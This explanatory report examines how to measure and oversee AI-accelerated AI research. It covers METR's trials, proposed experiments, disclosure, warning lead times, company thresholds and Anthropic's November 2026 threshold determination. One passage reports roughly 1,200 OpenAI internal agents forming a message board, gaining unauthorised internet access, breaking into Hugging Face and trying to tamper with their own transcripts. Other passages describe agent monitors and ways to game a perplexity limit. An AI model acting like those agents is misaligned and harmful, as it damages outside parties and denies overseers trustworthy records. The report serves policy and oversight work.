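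Cunningham and colleagues describe a small version of this test that METR has tried. METR compared how much people and AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, for the same money. People cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed-up. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the cost at which agents and people do equally well. If this horizon grows rapidly from one model to the next, agents are becoming able to use more research money productively. If it stays at a few thousand dollars, additional agents will soon stop helping. The published curve for agents comes from a single run, so it cannot yet show a trend.

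Naam raises a related problem for forecasts with huge numbers of agents. In the experiments he reviews, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount or less to performance on hard problems. If the first tenfold increase raises output from 1 to 2, the next raises it to 3 and the one after to 4. The percentage gain falls from 100 to 50 and then 33, so λ falls too, and the ratio in the table eventually drops below one. A test with only a few extra agents could miss this decline.

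**Hard-to-check tasks.** One way to run this test is to compare a model's time horizon on benchmarks with its horizon in real research. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal data show that models succeeded without help 80 percent of the time on research tasks about 15 minutes long. He would have expected about four hours based on GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark scores, or 16 times longer. The tasks are different, so the size of the gap means little by itself, but a gap that kept widening would suggest a growth spurt. OpenAI's figure for July was close to its average for the first seven months of the year. A widening gap would not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms alone, which could pass the first three tests and fail this one.

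Faster progress at several laboratories would be stronger evidence than faster progress at Anthropic alone, which could result from a good run of ideas or a slow period beforehand. The steady results at Google DeepMind and the small change at OpenAI count against a general acceleration so far, though both companies may be at an earlier stage. Companies also copy one another's methods, so a second laboratory that speeds up a few months later would not be fully independent evidence. Other laboratories cannot deliberately replicate Anthropic's speed-up because its redactions hide the cause.

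### Experiments that could supply the numbers

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that researchers had learned most of what they could from existing data, and that experiments were the best way to make further progress. They proposed three kinds of experiment.

The first experiment would test how much progress depends on compute by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing the improvements they found. Cunningham and colleagues extend the idea to labour, so that some teams get more people, some more chips and some both. This would measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

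The trial would be expensive, partly because it takes many teams to learn much from a small change in labour. Suppose labour and compute have equal weight in research effort. Doubling labour alone raises effort by 33 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by 41 percent if it is one. If similar teams typically differ by about 50 percent in output, the company would need nearly 600 teams in each group to detect that difference reliably. Increasing labour tenfold raises effort 1.8-fold if the elasticity is 0.5 and 3.2-fold if it is one, so about seven teams in each group would be enough.

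A company would not put ten times as many people on a team for an experiment, but it could easily give the team ten times as many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour in such a trial. The result would describe the agents in use at the time, which is what matters for the self-improvement loop. The main drawbacks would be the computing time used and any delay to the work of teams that received less than they wanted.

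A second set of experiments would test whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, an automated laboratory could make a lot of progress with few chips. Academic groups could do the early stages, but only a few companies can afford the final comparison, which requires a training run as large as those of the leading models.

The third kind of evidence would separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data, which historical studies cannot do well because both changed at once. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on both old and new data. If most of the gain came from the data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software explosion less likely. Small versions of this experiment are affordable, but their results might be misleading because a method's value can change with scale.

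Ho and Whitfill do not expect experiments to settle everything, because a trial with ten times as many agents is weak evidence about a laboratory with a million times as many, and economists could misread good data by fitting the wrong equation to it.

### What companies could publish

The companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues listed data that companies could measure and share, arranged here by the part of the calculation it would improve.

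| Quantity | Data they ask for |
|---|---|
| Return to research | Training compute of models since 2024; staff by seniority and role; spending on experiments by area; total research spending with an index of input prices |
| Response of research effort to capability | Spending on compute for AI researchers; randomised trials of more capable models; AI's results on real training problems; interviews about its weaknesses |
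| Response of capability to efficiency | Efficiency measured at several model sizes; compute used after the initial training |
| The slower loop through revenue | Spending on data; revenue over time; how better models affect the cost of raising money |

The price index is on the list because spending alone is misleading when chips get cheaper and wages do not. If a company doubles its research budget while the average price of its inputs falls by a third, its research effort has tripled. Measuring effort by the budget would make r look higher than it is.

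*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of measures, some of which concern people's ability to oversee the research. It recommends that companies begin with three that are fairly easy to collect: the number of researchers, how the company divides its compute, and capital's share of research spending. Recording how researchers spend their time and running randomised comparisons of people and AI would take more work. The paper also recommends measuring whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research.

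Chan and colleagues warn that no single measure tracks automation perfectly. Capital's share of spending, for example, rises if AI agents replace people, but also if a company buys more chips for ordinary experiments. If time records showed researchers moving from writing code to checking AI's work over the same period, replacement would be the more likely explanation.

To deal with commercial secrecy, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only totals for the whole industry. Outside groups could estimate headcounts and compute use from public sources. Industry totals would help estimate r, but they would hide an acceleration at one company if its rivals were slowing down.

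### The most informative measurement

The most useful single measurement would be how much a better model increases research effort, tested in a randomised trial inside a leading company. Cunningham and colleagues list such a trial as the ideal evidence for the middle term of their condition. That term is the least certain of the three, and it can account for the whole disagreement between the estimate of 1.8 and the estimate of "ten times too weak".

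When a company finishes a new model, it could give the model to a random half of its research teams for six weeks while the others use the old one. Both groups would keep the same people and chips. The company would then test every proposed improvement in the same way and compare the two groups' efficiency gains. Teams would probably object less than the developers in METR's trials did, because nobody would have to work without AI.

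The two models would need to differ by several index points. If they differed by only one, the company would need about 440 teams in each group to distinguish a gain of 9 percent per point from a gain of 15 percent, again assuming that similar teams differ by about 50 percent. If they differed by five, it would need about 18 teams in each group. It would need more if much of the extra effort went into duplicated work. The groups would also have to keep their discoveries to themselves until the trial ended.

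If each point of improvement in the model raises output by 9 percent, teams with a model five points better would get about one and a half times as much done. Holding the model back from half the teams for six weeks would therefore lose the company about one week of research. That loss would matter in a race between companies, but it is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

A company could publish the result as a single percentage without revealing its methods, which would avoid most of the secrecy that surrounded METR's report. It could also repeat the trial with each major model, so that researchers could see whether the gain per point was approaching the threshold. They would still need a good estimate of r to locate the threshold.

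## Whether the loop could be seen before it becomes dangerous

A six-week trial, followed by weeks of testing, is useful only if AI does not change much in the meantime. A fast loop is dangerous mainly because new abilities could arrive before anyone has measured them or built safeguards. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes a warning from OpenAI's 2023 safety framework that a burst of gains could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

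Some safeguards could speed up along with the threats. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that attackers and defenders in computer security could both work at the speed of AI. Defenders would find it harder to keep up in biology. Even if AI helps equally with designing viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time.

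AI does not have to do all the research for this to happen. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and objected that it overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research while people still did part of the work. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research.

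By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that neither the report nor the review applies to that model. METR had confirmed that an older model was safe, which provided little evidence about the safety of the newest one.

### How much warning there would be

Lead time is the interval between the first detectable sign of a dangerous acceleration and the danger, minus the time needed to measure the sign, report it and act on it. If those delays are longer than the interval, lead time is negative and safeguards take effect too late.

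In one example path calculated by Chan, Winter and colleagues, AI does all the research, the first doubling of efficiency takes four and a half months, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, so a year's worth at the original pace takes about five weeks. This is a fast path that leaves out shortages of compute and data and sets λ at 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace.

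Suppose that progress becomes dangerous at ten times the original pace, and that the agreed warning sign is a doubling of the pace, which happens after nine and a half months. The company publishes a report every three months, using data up to a month old. Its report in month 9 covers events up to month 8, when the pace is 1.7 times the original, still below the warning sign. The report in month 12 shows that the pace has more than doubled. Outside reviewers need a month to confirm this, and the company needs another four to build its safeguards. It finishes in month 17, about three days before progress becomes dangerous.

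| Change to the example | First report above the warning level | Safeguards ready | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 17 | 3 days |
| Monthly reports | Month 11 | Month 16 | 1 month |
| Warning level of 1.5 times the original pace | Month 9 | Month 14 | 3 months |
| Pace averaged over the previous six months | Month 15 | Month 20 | 3 months too late |

The last row is probably the most realistic. A laboratory that finishes a major model every few months cannot measure its exact pace on a given day. It has to average over several models, which understates the most recent acceleration. Lowering the warning level gains more time than reporting monthly, but it would also cause more false alarms. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration, from 1.3 to 3 times, includes both warning levels.

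Lead time depends even more on the strength of the loop. In the laboratory described earlier, with r at 1.2 and a first doubling that takes six months, the same quarterly reports would give more than two years of lead time.

The delays in the example are close to those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company promises a risk report every three to six months, with data no more than 30 days old, and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

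In practice, outside review has taken longer. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, and METR published its review 16 weeks after that date, on 5 November, as part of its wider investigation of the company. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October.

### What the companies watch for

The three leading companies have each described signs that would show AI is changing their research enough to call for stronger safeguards. The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

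| Company | Sign in what AI can do | Sign in the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could replace all its research scientists and engineers for at most five times the cost | "Double the rate of progress", plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI | Lower level: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Higher level: a superhuman research scientist | Higher level only: one model generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
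| Google DeepMind | Could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

In Anthropic's policy, doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so together they grow ninefold. Two normal years would bring 81-fold growth, so doubling the rate would mean growing 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would usually speed up progress much less than this. Anthropic (2026) changed the policy's wording in April, after readers had found it unclear on what doubling meant.

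The doubling must also hold relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it ever sustained without that help over at least three model generations. A continuation of the trend must also seem likely to cause even greater acceleration. A speed-up that Anthropic could recognise as a one-off would therefore not qualify, but Anthropic may not be able to tell at the time.

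The formula 1/(1 − s) gives the long-run effect of a fading loop of strength s. By this formula, the twofold pace in Anthropic's sign corresponds to a strength of 0.5, and the fivefold pace in OpenAI's to 0.8. If progress settles at each level, Anthropic's sign appears well before the loop can sustain itself, and OpenAI's appears when the loop is much closer to that point. If the loop is already running away, OpenAI's sign may appear too late. In the lead-time example, progress is five times as fast after 15 months and ten times as fast two months later, which leaves too little time to confirm that the fivefold pace has lasted several months.

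OpenAI would therefore have to rely for early warning on its lower level, which concerns ability. Google DeepMind gives no figure for its sign, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same acceleration was substantial.

Crossing Anthropic's threshold does not commit the company to stop. Its plan includes ambitious research into preventing theft of its models, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests for dangerous goals and outside review. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a company must argue convincingly that even a top-tier state or a malicious chief executive could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It says it cannot commit to that standard unilaterally, since less careful competitors would then set the pace. It promises to delay development only if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic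 risk is contained.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold, but that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR then used figures in the unredacted report to calculate that progress was already 1.97 times as fast. No existing method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. thezvi reports that by November, after reading METR's wider report, Cotra thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

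Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and its position changed over two weeks in documents written for investors. Zinner compares three versions:

- On 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
- On 10 November, it said that it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

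The day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That statement is compatible with the filing because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who followed only those would have missed the news.

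Counting expected acceleration gives earlier warning, since a benchmark trend bends only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't check the forecast. The filing does not identify the models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration, and Anthropic kept its forecasts for future models, among other material, out of METR's public report. Zinner adds that Anthropic was still assessing the data and planned to publish more.

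Forecasts in this field have also tended to underestimate the speed of progress. In 2025, METR wrote in introducing its pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects "in under a decade". A year later, Chan, Winter and colleagues extrapolated newer data and got mid-2028. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies these trends closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A company that also underestimates progress will recognise the threshold late, though probably still earlier than if it waited for benchmark results.

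It is also unclear what a threshold achieves if the company that wrote it decides what follows. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi predicted that laboratories would change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seemed harmless, but would act on an obvious danger even if no threshold had been crossed. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported that Anthropic was considering changes to its policy before it announced that it had met the threshold. The stated aim was to keep people in control of development.

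*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up. A pause in releases does not by itself slow the loop, because the loop runs on models the company uses internally. Anthropic also announced two measures that day that affect the loop more directly. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If one trip around the loop takes three months, the 14-day wait makes it about 15 percent longer.

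### Who can see what

Much of the evidence for a doubling at Anthropic came from unreleased models, which the public cannot test. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic's staff were using heavily for coding and agentic work in August. The company said it regularly trains exploratory models that it does not intend to release. Outsiders will miss more of the evidence the longer the pause in releases lasts.

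Outsiders know even less about what goes into the research. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of the research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's own ideas.

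Anthropic started to fill some of these gaps in September 2026 with metrics it plans to publish regularly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering at any one time on the company's busiest internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in August. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people read around 50 of them. If flagged transcripts grew tenfold and people still read 50, they would be reading one in 20,000 instead of one in 2,000.

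The same metrics give a rough idea of whether safety work is keeping up. In one sample week in July, about 6 percent of the compute for AI research went to safety. For research that AI carried out, the share was about 12 percent, so automation may be helping safety research at least as much as other research. But a single week is little evidence, and compute does not measure how much safer the models became.

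Even a company's own staff might not see everything. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents were supposed to complete security tests separately. Instead, the agents set up a message board, got unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with transcripts of their own work. If a company relies on such transcripts to follow its research, tampering could remove both a safeguard and a warning sign. Anthropic's policy recommends that, once research is highly automated, analysts consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

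### What companies might have to report

Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report three kinds of information to officials and independent auditors. The first would help estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is, and includes how a company divides its research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. The second would help detect the start of one, through measures such as AI's share of research contributions and the growth of algorithmic efficiency. The third is about control, and covers how a company decides to let AI do more of the research, who supervises the AI and what has gone wrong.

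The spending data would probably give the most warning. A company knows its budget before it runs experiments, but it can measure efficiency only after they produce results. Spending alone can't show that progress has sped up, but a sudden shift of compute towards AI researchers would be a reason to check more often.

Existing laws do not require most of this. Chan, Winter and colleagues find that mandatory reporting either does not adequately cover AI used inside companies or does not specify what to measure. Toner and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in January, noting that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

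Reports also take time to write and can omit things, so Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that independent evaluators could test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies permanently. American nuclear regulators already station inspectors at power plants. In the lead-time example, a permanent evaluator could notice the doubling within days instead of waiting two and a half months for the next quarterly report.

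Sarma and colleagues emphasise a different reason for oversight. AI research agents have insider access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so an attacker who took control of one could subtly influence future AI systems. A government that only tracked the pace of progress would miss this risk. Monitoring what the agents do would help with both problems.

Companies have a real reason to keep some of the information secret because, as McCandlish argued in the statement ETV Bharat published, it could help rivals go faster. If a rival learned that a particular use of AI agents had tripled the rate of useful experiments, it could copy the method within weeks, and the disclosure would shorten the lead time it was meant to provide.

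This argument is much stronger for methods than for totals. A company can reveal that its progress has doubled, and even that AI takes a fifth of its research budget, without explaining how its agents find better algorithms. Officials and auditors could also see details that the public does not. thezvi suggests that the US Congress should obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. Officials could still leak confidential reports, however, and Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow AI research could use it to hold back every company except a favoured one.

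Their paper has co-authors from the companies its proposals would regulate, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Some senior people in the industry therefore seem to accept that voluntary disclosure is not enough, although co-authoring the paper does not commit their companies to anything.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

Information is useful only if someone has decided how to respond to bad results. OpenAI has proposed that companies agree to limit how capable their models may become, and has suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity has practical advantages over the measures in most company policies. An inspector could calculate it on text the company has never seen, without interviewing anyone or estimating what progress would have been without AI. It can also be measured during training,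 months before a trend in benchmark scores would be clear.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December 2026 that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4 but has similar perplexity, which supports the first objection. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to build models that scored noticeably better than GPT-4, they could still have built every reasoning model up to GPT-5.2.

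That history also shows how a company could get around the limit by stopping the initial training just short of the agreed score and using the remaining compute for later stages of training. Those stages also make models more useful as AI researchers, so the loop could speed up while every model stayed within the limit.
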